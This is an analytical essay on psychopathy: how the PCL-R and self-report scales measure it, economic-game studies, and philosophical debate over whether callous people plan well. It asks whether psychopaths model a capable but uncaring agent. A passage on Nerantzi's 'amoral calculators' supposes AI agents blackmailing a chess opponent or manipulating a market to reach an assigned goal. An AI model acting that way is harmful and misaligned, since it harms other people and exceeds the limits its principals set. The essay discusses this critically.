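# Psychopathy and cognitive competence: does it model a capable agent that does not care about others?

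## What psychopathy is and how it is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsivity and antisocial conduct. People high in it lie easily, form shallow attachments and feel little guilt. Many of them also drift from one thing to the next and break the law. Psychologists have studied the pattern mostly in prisoners, because it helps predict who will reoffend. Psychopathy also seems to show that a mind can work well without caring about other people, and some writers have compared artificial agents with psychopaths for this reason.

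Psychopathy can model a capable agent that does not care about others only if psychopathic people are both indifferent to others and good at getting what they want. Whether they are depends a good deal on how psychologists decide who counts as psychopathic, since people score higher on the usual instrument both for being indifferent and for living badly.

### From Cleckley to the checklist

The modern concept of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) described patients who seemed charming and sane but wrecked their lives for no evident reason. *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed* (Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues, 2015) summarises his 16 criteria, which included superficial charm, lack of guilt, dishonesty, absence of anxiety, poor judgment and failure to follow a coherent life plan. They also included good "intelligence",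 a word Cleckley kept in quotation marks, so his definition made psychopaths both clever and bad at running their lives.

Cleckley did not think these patients were typically violent or cruel. According to Patrick (2010), in *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy*, Cleckley saw the harm they did as a by-product of their shallow and feckless natures, while contemporaries who worked with criminals considered coldness and exploitation central. The psychologist Robert Hare later turned Cleckley's criteria into a rating scale, which he developed on prisoners. Its current form, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is the standard instrument. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) points out that the PCL-R gives more weight to crime and a deviant way of life than Cleckley did.

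A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, according to how well it fits. Totals run from 0 to 40, and 30 is the usual cut-off. Raters in research settings agree closely. Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, report that their group has two people independently rate about a tenth of its interviews, with an agreement of .96, where 1 would be perfect. Close agreement does not guarantee that any single score is sound, and Hare and Neumann (2009), in *Psychopathy*, warn that clinicians may be biased when they score people for one side in a court case.

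The items fall into two factors, each with two facets. Factor 1 covers a person's emotional life and dealings with others, and Factor 2 covers conduct. The table follows Hare and Neumann's grouping, and its last two columns show the scores of two imaginary men, a schemer and a drifter.

| Part of the PCL-R | Items | Maximum | Schemer | Drifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal facet (Factor 1) | pathological lying; conning and manipulation; glib charm; grandiose sense of self-worth | 8 | 8 | 4 |
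| Affective facet (Factor 1) | callousness and lack of empathy; lack of remorse; shallow affect; failure to accept responsibility | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lifestyle facet (Factor 2) | impulsivity; lack of realistic, long-term goals; irresponsibility; need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Antisocial facet (Factor 2) | poor behavioural controls; criminal versatility; juvenile delinquency; early behavioural problems; revocation of conditional release | 10 | 8 | 10 |
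| Neither factor | many short-term marital relationships; promiscuous sexual behaviour | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 40 | 30 | 30 |

### Two routes to a score of 30

Both men get the full 2 points on fifteen items and nothing on the other five. They have ten items in common: both lie, con people, refuse responsibility, live off others, crave stimulation, sleep around and have long and varied criminal records that go back to childhood. The schemer also scores for glib charm, grandiosity, callousness, shallow affect and lack of remorse. The drifter scores instead for impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor behavioural controls, a lack of realistic goals and a string of short marriages, so he reaches the cut-off with no points for callousness or lack of remorse. Only the schemer, who reaches it with no points for impulsivity or aimlessness, looks much like a capable agent that does not care about others.

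Hare and Neumann would call such cases atypical. The two factors correlate strongly, and in their view a person with real psychopathy scores high on both. They cite research in which Factor 2 predicted violence less well among people low on Factor 1. Their view fairly describes the average high scorer, but a person can reach the cut-off without scoring high on both factors. For this reason, some researchers want a stricter rule. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) required at least one trait from every dimension in their own working definitions.

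Prisoners in general score higher on some facets than on others. The 811 men whom Rodriguez and colleagues assessed averaged 6.1 out of 10 on the lifestyle facet and 6.4 out of 10 on the antisocial facet, but only 2.7 out of 8 on the interpersonal facet, which includes charm and skilled deceit. These traits, which make fictional psychopaths seem so capable, were the least pronounced part of the pattern in this sample.

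The scoring also complicates all the later evidence about planning, because "impulsivity" and "lack of realistic, long-term goals" are themselves PCL-R items. The checklist therefore partly defines a high scorer as a poor planner. If a researcher selects men with scores above 30 and finds little planning in their lives, the selection explains part of that finding.

The two items account for 4 of the 40 points, and irresponsibility and poor behavioural controls, which are closely related, account for another 4. A man who scores zero on all four can get at most 32. To reach 30 he can lose only 2 of the remaining points, so he needs at least 6 of the 8 for childhood trouble, delinquency, revoked release and varied crime. A man who is as callous and manipulative as the checklist allows, but also patient, reliable and self-controlled, with an orderly childhood and no criminal record, can score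 at most 24. That is 6 points below the usual cut-off and 1 below the cut-off of 25 that some European studies use, so the person who would best fit the comparison with a capable, uncaring agent cannot qualify as a psychopath on this checklist.

Researchers have two partial remedies. They can measure planning independently, with laboratory tasks or with outcomes that the rater did not see. They can also look at Factor 1 separately, since none of its eight items concerns planning. Researchers usually isolate Factor 1 by statistically removing whatever it shares with Factor 2, but Hare and Neumann object that this makes it hard to know what remains. Their objection is reasonable, because the adjusted score may describe few actual people. The unadjusted Factor 1 score avoids this problem but still partly reflects Factor 2.

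### A matter of degree

Taxometric studies suggest that psychopathy is a matter of degree, although the word "psychopath" implies a separate kind of person. These studies use statistics to look for a natural boundary between people who have a condition and people who lack it. Hare and Neumann accept that psychopathy is a continuum and defend the cut-off score for psychopathy as a convenience, like the ones doctors use for obesity or high blood pressure.

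The choice of cutoff score greatly affects who is classified as psychopathic. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* studied 262 young violent offenders, of whom 15.2 per cent scored at least 25 and only 4.2 per cent scored at least 30.

Rodriguez and colleagues cite estimates that under 1 per cent of the general population meets the criteria for psychopathy, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of prisoners. Prisoners tend to have long criminal records, which raise their scores. Both figures are rough. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples of adults outside prison, totalling 11,497 people, and found a prevalence of 4.5 per cent across all instruments, but 1.2 per cent for the PCL-R and its short version, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.7 per cent. In a later survey of 682 Spanish adults, they applied several definitions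 to one personality questionnaire and put the share at about 0.55 per cent. Women in custody score lower than men, and the 2021 review estimates that 10 to 12 per cent of female prisoners reach the cut-off.

Psychopathy also differs from antisocial personality disorder, the closest diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual. The association introduced that diagnosis in 1980 and based it on easily observed misconduct, because it thought traits such as shallow emotion were too hard to rate reliably. A person can therefore receive the diagnosis without being especially callous. According to Hare and Neumann, the disorder is at least three times as common as psychopathy in clinical and forensic populations. Although most psychopathic people meet its criteria, most people who meet them are not psychopathic. Research on the disorder is therefore weak evidence about people who lack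 concern for others, and studies that mix the two groups need careful interpretation.

### Questionnaires, boldness and the meaning of r

The PCL-R needs a long interview and a case file, and most people outside prisons and hospitals have no such file. Researchers who study students, employees or the general public mostly use self-report questionnaires. Four are common, and they measure slightly different things.

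The Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R) has 154 items. Its first factor, fearless dominance, covers social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress. Its second, self-centred impulsivity, covers egocentricity, rebelliousness, blaming others and carefree lack of planning. The inventory also measures coldheartedness, which belongs to neither factor. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM), which Patrick's group developed, has 58 items and scores three traits separately. Boldness is social assurance, calm under stress and tolerance of danger. Meanness is callous and exploitative indifference to others. Disinhibition is weak impulse control with little regard for later consequences.

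The other two measures appear in *The Relationship Between the Three Models of Emotional Intelligence and Psychopathy*. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) has 26 items, 16 on selfish and manipulative attitudes and 10 on impulsive, self-defeating behaviour. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP) has 64 items, divided into four scales that follow the four facets of the PCL-R.

The PPI-R and the TriPM measure boldness directly, while the LSRP leaves it out. The PCL-R captures some of it, mainly through its interpersonal facet. The SRP also captures some. In *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, SRP totals correlated .72 with meanness, .63 with disinhibition and only .34 with boldness. Researchers disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy at all. Boldness is the most useful of the three traits to the person who has it, so questionnaires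 that include it will tend to make psychopathic people look more competent.

Bad planning also raises scores on these questionnaires, but the TriPM scores it separately, as part of disinhibition, so researchers can study the effects of meanness without it. In Patrick's data, meanness correlates about .4 with disinhibition, so people who score high on meanness are somewhat more likely than others to be impulsive, though many are not. Meanness correlates less strongly with boldness, at about .2.

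A correlation, written *r*, runs from -1 to 1. At 0, a person's score on one measure does not help predict their score on the other, and at 1 it predicts it exactly. Patrick cites a large study in which PCL-R totals correlated .43 with the PPI, the original version of the inventory, and .30 with the LSRP. The square of *r* is the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 18 and 9 per cent. With a correlation of .30, someone above average on the LSRP has about a 60 per cent chance of being above average on the PCL-R, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Two instruments that are both said to measure psychopathy can therefore pick out largely different people.

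Some of the gap may come from asking manipulative people to describe themselves. Lilienfeld and colleagues think this worry is overstated, because high scorers on the questionnaires tend to score low on measures of impression management, and people who know them largely confirm what they report. Hare and Neumann are less confident, and argue that self-report is not particularly good at detecting the interpersonal and affective traits. Those are the traits that bear on concern for others, so a null result about such concern deserves less trust if it comes from a questionnaire than if it comes from the PCL-R.

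### Three kinds of competence, and the meaning of d

"Capable" needs to be defined as carefully as "psychopathic". In this literature, intelligence means what IQ tests measure. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated it for 642 of the prisoners they studied, using a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning about visual patterns. The mean was 98.9, close to the general average of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of 13.4. The researchers had excluded men with scores below 65.

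The usual measure of the gap between two groups is *d*, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. If the more psychopathic men in this sample averaged 6.7 IQ points below the rest, *d* would be 0.5 in size. By convention that is a medium effect, but the groups would still overlap a great deal, with about 31 per cent of the lower group scoring above the average of the higher group. A *d* of 0.2 would amount to fewer than 3 points. Some studies compare groups and report *d*, while others correlate scores and report *r*. A *d* of 0.5 between groups of equal size corresponds to an *r* of about .24.

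Executive function is the mental abilities that control thought and action: holding back an automatic response, switching between tasks, keeping information in working memory and updating it, and planning. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it separately from IQ. In their planning task, the Tower Test, people build a series of towers and are scored on accuracy, number of moves and time. Someone with a large vocabulary can still do badly at such a task.

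Strategic competence is the ability to choose effective means to one's own long-term ends and to keep to them. It draws on intelligence and executive function, but no test of either measures it directly. In the Tower Test, for example, the examiner sets the goal, the task takes only minutes, and nothing more attractive comes along to distract the person. Cleckley's patients could reason well enough about a problem put to them in the consulting room, yet suddenly throw away a job or a marriage. Evidence about strategic competence therefore has to come largely from how people's lives go, which is hard to interpret. Someone who walks out of a good job may have failed to carry out a plan or may never have had one, and income and convictions also depend on luck, upbringing and what the person wanted.

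## The view that psychopathy shows intelligence without concern

Some writers conclude from psychopathy that a mind could come to understand people very well without caring what happens to them. Psychopaths can tell what other people want and fear, often well enough to exploit it, and they know which acts the law and ordinary morality forbid. Yet they feel little or no remorse when they hurt someone. They therefore look like a counterexample to the common assumption that anyone who really understood what suffering is like for someone else would mind causing it.

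Moral philosophers argue over a similar figure, the "amoralist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes him as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is indifferent to them. The existence of psychopaths suggests that there are such people. Nerantzi (2025), in *All AIs are Psychopaths*, quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote from prison that he knew a range of emotions only through words, reading and his imagination.

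*Notes on Psychopathy*, a set of annotated excerpts, applies the argument to AI. Psychopaths are fully human, and many had a normal upbringing. If they turned out to be healthy, not universally stupid or bad at gaining wealth and power, and still destructive and amoral, then human values would look fragile, and nobody should count on an AI to be nice to us. This argument is hard to dismiss because a machine would start with much less in common with people than a psychopath does.

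*Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* reports an experiment in which people decided how much of another player's investment to return. Those with stronger psychopathic traits knew what others expected of them, but gave those expectations less weight and were less moved by the prospect of guilt. The sample was non-clinical, so the result concerns differences of degree among fairly ordinary people.

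It is less clear whether psychopaths understand morality itself. Nerantzi reports that when researchers asked why it is wrong to hit a child, some psychopaths answered that it is not socially acceptable. They may know what morality requires and ignore it, or they may have missed part of what makes the act wrong. *Psychopathy and internalism* (2020) takes the middle position that their capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch held that people need to be morally responsive to judge moral matters accurately. In *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, Denham tests this view against studies of psychopaths. If Murdoch was right, a person who lacks concern also lacks some moral knowledge. Defenders of the argument do better to rely on factual understanding of what people believe, want and will do, which is all an agent needs to exploit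 them.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument can support two conclusions. The weak claim is that a person can be intelligent without caring about others. The strong claim is that a person who lacks concern need not lack anything else, so callous people think, plan and learn as well as they would if they cared.

One good case is enough to prove the weak claim. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, mentions a candidate from Cleckley's writings, a businessman who used his charm and taste for risk to get ahead at work, though he had an occasional affair or drinking spree. Abbott might also serve, since the weak claim requires understanding, not success. Neither case is conclusive, because the first rests on a psychiatrist's impression and the second on a convict's account of himself. Still, rejecting the weak claim means holding that every intelligent person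 has some concern for others, which is hard to believe.

No collection of such cases can prove the strong claim. A smoker who runs marathons at 80 does not show that smoking is harmless, since he may have started with unusually good lungs. A callous businessman may likewise be clever enough to make up for damage to his judgment. To test the strong claim, researchers have to compare groups of more and less callous people who are otherwise alike. The weak claim could be true even if the groups differed, because many psychopaths would still be clever if they averaged ten IQ points below everyone else.

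*Notes on Psychopathy* asks whether psychopaths are *universally* unintelligent or ineffective, so it needs only the weak claim. A writer needs something close to the strong claim to use psychopaths to predict how well an uncaring agent would plan, or whether it would wreck its own projects.

### Nerantzi's "amoral calculators"

Nerantzi, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, starts from newspaper headlines that call AI systems psychopaths and asks what AI systems and psychopaths have in common. She finds that both lack moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion, and that both are instrumentally rational, meaning that they can adopt suitable means to their ends. She calls them "amoral calculators". The AI agents she has in mind choose whatever action best achieves an assigned goal. Such an agent might blackmail its opponent to win a game of chess, or manipulate a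 market to make a profit.

She does not think the likeness is literal, because psychopaths are conscious human beings, while there is too little evidence that AI systems are conscious or can feel anything. Psychopaths could in principle have moral emotions but do not, whereas AI agents lack them because they have no feelings at all. AI agents also pursue goals that others set for them.

Nerantzi's main interest is responsibility. Some philosophers would excuse psychopaths because psychopaths cannot respond to moral reasons, while others would blame them because they can reason about what to do. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, but most legal writers deny that AI agents can be responsible, partly because AI agents lack moral emotions. Nerantzi sees a possible inconsistency and leaves open how to resolve it. If lacking moral emotions excuses AI agents, it may also excuse psychopaths.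 If it does not excuse psychopaths, it cannot by itself exempt AI agents, although their lack of consciousness still might.

Her legal argument requires only a modest kind of rationality. A defendant must know what he is doing and be able to act on reasons, and a man can meet that standard while ruining his own life. She offers only weak evidence that psychopaths are rational in a stronger sense. She points out that they are not delusional and that cognitive impairment is not a criterion for psychopathy. But by her own list, the PCL-R items include impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. She also cites work on psychopathic people who succeed in white-collar jobs. This evidence is more relevant, but its strength depends on the quality of the studies of executives.

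One of Nerantzi's examples is evidence against this view. Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He struggled to choose a doctor's appointment, took irrational risks and could not wait for rewards. Nerantzi concludes that emotions help people make decisions, but holds that psychopaths lack only the moral ones. Her comparison depends on this, because if psychopaths also lack ordinary fear of bad outcomes, for example, they may calculate badly.

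### The comparison with *homo economicus*

Nerantzi links psychopaths and AI agents through *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory. Two games show how closely real people resemble him. In the dictator game, one player divides money and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the division, in which case neither gets anything. *Homo economicus* would give nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, he would offer the least he thought the other player would accept, and would himself accept any offer above zero.

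Osumi and Ohira (2017), in *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, asked 348 Japanese students to imagine dividing 1,000 yen. For each extra point on the LSRP's scale of callous and manipulative attitudes, students offered a stranger about 9 yen less in the dictator game, but only 3 yen less in the ultimatum game, where the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. With friends, the scores made no clear difference to offers. The more callous students were therefore most selfish towards strangers who could not reject the offer, as the comparison with *homo economicus* predicts. But on these figures, a student one standard deviation above the average for callousness would still give a stranger roughly 320 yen in the dictator game, where *homo economicus* would give nothing, although no real money was at stake.

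Prisoners fit the comparison less well. In *Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman studied offenders with primary psychopathy, which they define by low anxiety. According to Osumi and Ohira, these men made low offers in the dictator game and fairly generous ones in the ultimatum game, which looks calculating. However, they were unusually likely to reject unfair offers, giving up money to punish the other player. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* contrasts this with an earlier study by Osumi and Ohira, in which people with strong psychopathic tendencies accepted unfair offers more often than others. The prison result is based on only six primary psychopaths. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* found no link between PCL-R scores and choices in such games, but with 35 men it could easily have missed one.

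*In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) looked directly for calculating egoists among 446 residents of wealthy Tokyo suburbs. In games played for money, 31 of them kept all of it in every round, and these people had high IQs and decided deliberately. Another 39 were almost as selfish but chose on impulse. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2014), in *Spotted at last*, objects that the first group's average IQ was only 107, that its members overlapped with everyone else, and that selfish people are not necessarily rational in other ways. These objections are fair, but the 31 still support the weak claim, at least for strangers and small sums. The study offers little support for the strong claim, because impulsive egoists were slightly more common than deliberate ones. The researchers also picked both groups by their choices in the games, not by psychopathic traits.

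### Are subclinical psychopaths a real group?

Nerantzi restricts her comparison to "subclinical" psychopaths, whom she defines as scoring as high as clinical psychopaths on Factor 1 but having only mildly raised scores on Factor 2. They are cold and manipulative without being impulsive, violent or erratic. Her definition includes the patient, orderly and callous man who can score no more than 24 on the PCL-R.

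Defining psychopathy to exclude impulsive and erratic people could also make the argument circular. A writer who does this cannot then cite the self-control of the remaining people as evidence that callousness does not harm planning.

Some people do seem to roughly fit the description. In *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores*, Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues (2019) used a statistical method to sort 215 violent offenders from Berlin into four groups by the similarity of their facet scores. They then compared the groups on a standard inventory of problems that predict reoffending. Higher scores in the last three columns mean more problems.

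| Group | Men | Mean PCL-R total | All problems (maximum 54) | Education and work | Alcohol and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical psychopaths: high on both factors | 15 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Callous-conning: high on Factor 1 only | 38 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Sociopathic: high on Factor 2 only | 57 | 17.4 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| General offenders: low on both | 105 | 7.6 | 19.0 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

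The callous-conning men, about 18 per cent of the sample, come closest to Nerantzi's type. They had neither more nor less trouble with education, work, alcohol or drugs than general offenders, which suggests that callousness without impulsivity need not harm a person's working life. However, their odds of committing another offence were nearly three times as high. All of them had gone to prison for a violent crime, so the sample leaves out any callous people who stayed out of court.

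The label makes these men sound like stronger examples than they are. They scored high on Factor 1 only by the standards of a sample that averaged 4.6 points out of 16, though the researchers worked from files alone, which tends to lower scores. Lehmann and colleagues consider many Factor 2 traits essential to psychopathy, so they do not regard these men as full psychopaths. The researchers also had some choice in where to draw the boundaries between groups. One statistical test favoured three groups, but they settled on four, partly because earlier studies had done so. Larger samples from several countries show similar profiles, so the callous-conning group is probably a real region of a continuum, but not a separate kind of person.

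Wealth or intelligence may also explain why some callous people score low on Factor 2. The psychologist James Blair and his colleagues, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Psychopathy*, suggest that people with more money or intelligence have more ways to get what they want and so less need of crime. They expect some well-off people to have the same emotional deficit as criminal psychopaths without the full syndrome. If they are right, a researcher who selects callous people with low Factor 2 scores will tend to select people who were already clever or privileged, and their success will be weak evidence of the effects of callousness. Nerantzi's restriction is therefore legitimate for the weak claim, which needs only examples. For the strong claim, researchers have to study how everyone high on Factor 1 fares, including the impulsive ones.

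### What the view has to show

Psychopathic people are a good model of an agent that cares about nobody only if they lack concern even for their friends. Selfishness towards strangers does not show this. In Osumi and Ohira's games, callous students treated friends almost as fairly as other students did. They may have cared about their friends, or they may have thought that a cheated friend could retaliate later, and the results are consistent with either motive.

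The view also requires that people with psychopathy have both intact intelligence and intact planning, as measured by tests that are not used to identify psychopathy.

Finally, for this view to hold, psychopathic people must do well by their own standards. A man who wants excitement and cares little about old age has not failed just because his life looks chaotic to a psychologist. But if researchers infer his aims from whatever he ends up doing, he can never fail. So they need evidence of what he wanted beforehand, or outcomes that he plainly tried to avoid. For example, a man who lies to stay out of prison but keeps going back has failed by his own standards.

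## The view that psychopaths reason badly about their own interests

On the opposing view, psychopaths regularly fail by their own standards, and whatever makes them careless of others also makes them careless of themselves. In *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits*, the philosopher Gary Watson (2013) points out that psychopaths are egocentric yet typically fail to look after themselves, and he explores the idea that this failure and their disregard for others have the same cause. If they do, a person who cared nothing for others but managed his own life well would be close to a contradiction, and psychopathy would be a poor model of a capable agent that does not care about others.

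### Robbery to save a walk

Cleckley's criteria, which Fandom's psychology wiki lists in full, include poor judgment, the lack of a life plan, failure to learn from experience, and antisocial behaviour with inadequate motives. The encyclopedia entry *Psychopathic Personality*, which cites his book, describes someone who keeps offending after punishments that would make an ordinary person stop. He can state excellent rules and plans for himself but seems to learn nothing important from what happens to him. Even his lies are puzzling, because an ordinary liar usually has a motive that other people can understand.

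Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* retells a case from a 1993 book by Robert Hare. On his way to a party, a man decided to buy some beer, then realised he had forgotten his wallet. He did not want to walk back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and seriously injured the attendant. Anyone of normal intelligence could have seen that walking home for the wallet was better than going to prison.

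Garcia (2022), in *Volitions, préoccupations prudentielles, et réflexivité dans la psychopathie*, describes Watson's answer to the suggestion that the man simply cared more about the party than about prison. Psychopaths do want to live comfortably and stay out of prison, but these wishes fail to restrain even petty criminal impulses, when nothing especially tempting or exciting is at stake. Thrill-seeking is a poor explanation of a trivial theft, though a thrill-seeker might knowingly risk prison for a big enough thrill. Psychopaths also regret the harm they do to themselves about as little as the harm they do to others, as one would expect if the two kinds of carelessness had a single cause.

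### How one defect could cause both failings

Jeanette Kennett, a philosopher who defends a broadly Kantian view of morality, argues that psychopaths are at best rational in the short term. They can find a means to an immediate end, though often a "grossly disproportionate" one, as in the robbery. But they have no coherent, lasting idea of what they want. Wonderly gives the example of a psychopath who plans to become a professional athlete but by the end of the day decides to be a doctor instead, with no training for either career and no plan to get any.

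Put together, Kennett's and Watson's arguments run roughly like this:

1. An impulse presses on a person now. His future good, such as being out of prison next year, usually does not, so it can guide him only if he can stand back from the impulse and ask whether it is worth acting on.
2. Other people's good is similar. Their pain does not hurt him, so it can guide him only if he can stand back and treat it as a reason.
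3. Someone who cannot stand back will therefore neglect both.
4. Psychopaths neglect both, and an inability to stand back would explain why.

Kennett and Steve Matthews conclude that rational but amoral agents probably do not exist, because a person needs the same abilities to hold his own life together as to respond to moral claims. They rely partly on Kennett's observation that children begin to reflect on and control their desires at about the age when they start to tell moral rules from mere conventions. This is weak evidence, since children acquire many unrelated abilities at about the same age.

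Heidi Maibom's 2005 argument, as Wonderly summarises it, starts from more ordinary faults. Psychopaths are impulsive, overrate their own abilities and are slow to change course when things go badly. As a result, they often fail to take the steps their goals require or to consider foreseeable consequences. The same faults make it hard for them to ask whether everyone could act on the principle they are acting on, which Kant thought morality demands. Maibom therefore thinks bad practical reasoning may explain their immorality.

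Other versions of the argument concern time. According to Garcia, Watson calls psychopaths "insufficiently diachronic", meaning they are too loosely connected to their own past and future to keep commitments. Kennett and Matthews suggest that psychopaths are bad at "mental time travel", the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future. The philosopher Neil Levy adds that this would weaken their grasp of what a person is, and so of what it means to harm one. Garcia finds such an impairment plausible but thinks it needs much more investigation.

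These arguments plausibly explain why someone might be both callous and reckless, but they do not show that the two must go together. Plenty of impulsive people are kind. A man who gives his rent money to a friend in trouble may act without standing back from his impulse, but he is still moved by his friend's trouble. Watson could reply that a kind impulse is not real regard for someone, because it may vanish with the mood. Even so, an inability to stand back does not explain how this man differs from a psychopath.

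The argument also fails in the other direction, which matters more for the capable psychopath. A person who stands back from an impulse can consider other people's interests and still give them no weight. Paul Litton tries to close this gap in *Responsibility status of the psychopath* (2008). In a passage that Wonderly quotes, he argues that anyone who can govern himself rationally can also understand and act on moral considerations. Even if Litton is right, a patient, calculating man who could respond to others' suffering but never does would still be a capable agent who does not care about other people.

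### Damasio and the need for feeling

According to Antonio Damasio's somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis, people avoid bad options more through feeling than through reflection. When an action turns out badly, a person's body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a sinking stomach, and the brain links the reaction to that kind of action. When the person later considers something similar, a faint version of the reaction returns and marks the option as bad before they have worked through the consequences. These markers quickly rule out most bad options and give distant losses weight in the present decision. Without them, a person might be able to describe the consequences of an action perfectly well and still not be put off.

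Elliot, Damasio's brain-injured patient, is the best-known example. In a passage that Nerantzi quotes, Damasio suggests that Elliot could still think about what to do, but so coldly that he could not assign different values to different options, which left his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat".

Some patients with similar injuries also behave inappropriately towards others, although their judgment is intact. Garcia cites work from 1985 by Eslinger and Damasio on such patients, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The philosopher Adina Roskies, whose work Wonderly describes, argues that these patients keep their moral beliefs but are no longer inclined to act on them. A single injury can therefore impair both prudence and morality, which makes it more credible that the two failings share a cause in psychopaths.

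A remark by one of Hare's subjects, a rapist with a high PCL-R score, suggests how this might work in psychopathy. He said he did not understand why his victims were frightened: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he meant it, the same emotional gap kept fear from deterring him from danger and left him with no experience from which to understand his victims' fear.

But Elliot is an imperfect model of a psychopath. He got stuck over choosing a doctor's appointment, while the man who wanted beer made up his mind almost at once. Psychopaths are also quick to anger and often want things badly, so they seem strongly drawn to whatever is most immediate rather than indifferent between their options. Elliot's impatience and appetite for irrational risks fit psychopathy better than his indecision does. Brain injuries are also a poor guide to how many causes are at work, because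 one injury can damage several neighbouring systems with different functions.

Garcia combines the emotional and the reflective accounts. He argues that because psychopaths feel so little, they rarely deliberate. Someone whose past mistakes never upset him has little reason to ask whether his desires are worth acting on. Garcia compares the psychopath to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "wanton", someone who can reason but does not care which of his desires moves him. A wanton differs from a weak-willed person, who decides what is best and then gives in to temptation. A weak-willed gambler might give a friend his bank card for the evening, which a wanton would see no reason to do.

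Garcia's evidence that psychopaths seldom deliberate is less convincing than his account of why. He relies heavily on the PCL-R's own items for impulsivity and lack of long-term goals, which makes the argument circular. He also cites better evidence, a gambling task in which psychopathic participants lost money by choosing cards that paid quickly.

### Nichols's objection

Shaun Nichols uses psychopaths to attack moral rationalism, the view that moral judgments are judgments about reasons and depend on our capacity to reason. His evidence comes from a task in which people judge whether moral offences, such as hitting someone or pulling their hair, are worse than breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school, and whether their wrongness depends less on authority. Psychopaths did badly on it in early research, but four-year-olds find it fairly easy and many people with severe cognitive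 disabilities do well. So poor reasoning is unlikely to explain why psychopaths fail, and Nichols blames a defective emotional response to others' suffering. If he is right, any bad planning by psychopaths might have a quite different cause from their failure on this task.

Maibom has a good reply to part of this. If a lack of fear stops someone from learning through punishment, the fault begins in emotion, but it is also a fault of reasoning, because learning from bad results is a rational ability. This makes Nichols's view compatible with a common cause, though it gives little reason to believe in one.

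Later findings have also weakened the evidence that Nichols and his opponents share. Garcia cites a 2012 study by Aharoni's team in which total psychopathy scores did not predict how well people told moral rules from conventions. He also cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, which found only an extremely weak link between psychopathy and impaired moral judgment. These findings weaken Kennett's case as well as Nichols's, since she too cites psychopaths' trouble with the distinction. They weaken Watson's less, because his hypothesis concerns what psychopaths have regard for, and a person can judge correctly that an act is wrong without caring.

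Wonderly raises a harder problem for anyone who traces psychopaths' moral failings and their general failings of reason to a common cause. A single defect should damage both roughly equally, yet the moral failings seem much worse. One possible reply is that hunger, pain and other people's threats push even a reckless man to look after himself a little, while nothing similar pushes him to look after a stranger. But sympathy does that in most people, so the reply assumes that psychopaths also lack sympathy. An inability to stand back was supposed to explain their indifference without this extra defect.

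### How much the stories prove

Philosophers in this debate rely a good deal on anecdotes. The robbery for beer money comes from Hare's book, and Kennett and Matthews, who also discuss it, call the man's behaviour not just immoral but "stupid". The story is memorable because the crime was so pointless, whereas nobody records a psychopath walking home to get a forgotten wallet.

Cleckley's cases have a similar weakness. He met his subjects as a psychiatrist, so he mostly saw people whose lives had already gone wrong. The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"* describes him as wanting to treat patients whom psychiatry had overlooked. That aim may have drawn him to people whose misconduct was pointless, since pointless misconduct looks more like an illness than profitable fraud does. Researchers have often appealed to Cleckley when arguing over what psychopathy is, but *Cleckley's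 psychopaths* was the first study to rate his 15 detailed cases systematically, against his own 16 criteria and 33 other traits.

Maibom herself warns in *What can philosophers learn from psychopathy?* (2018) against quick conclusions about empathy, decision-making and their roles in moral judgment. Her warning applies to both sides, since a story about a cunning fraudster is no better evidence that callous people plan well than the robbery is that they plan badly. The stories do show that some people are both callous and self-destructive, but not that the two traits have a single cause.

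### Testing for a common cause

Callousness and imprudence may go together in psychopaths largely because both traits raise a person's score on the PCL-R. People who have both are also more likely to come to the attention of a court or hospital than people who are only callous.

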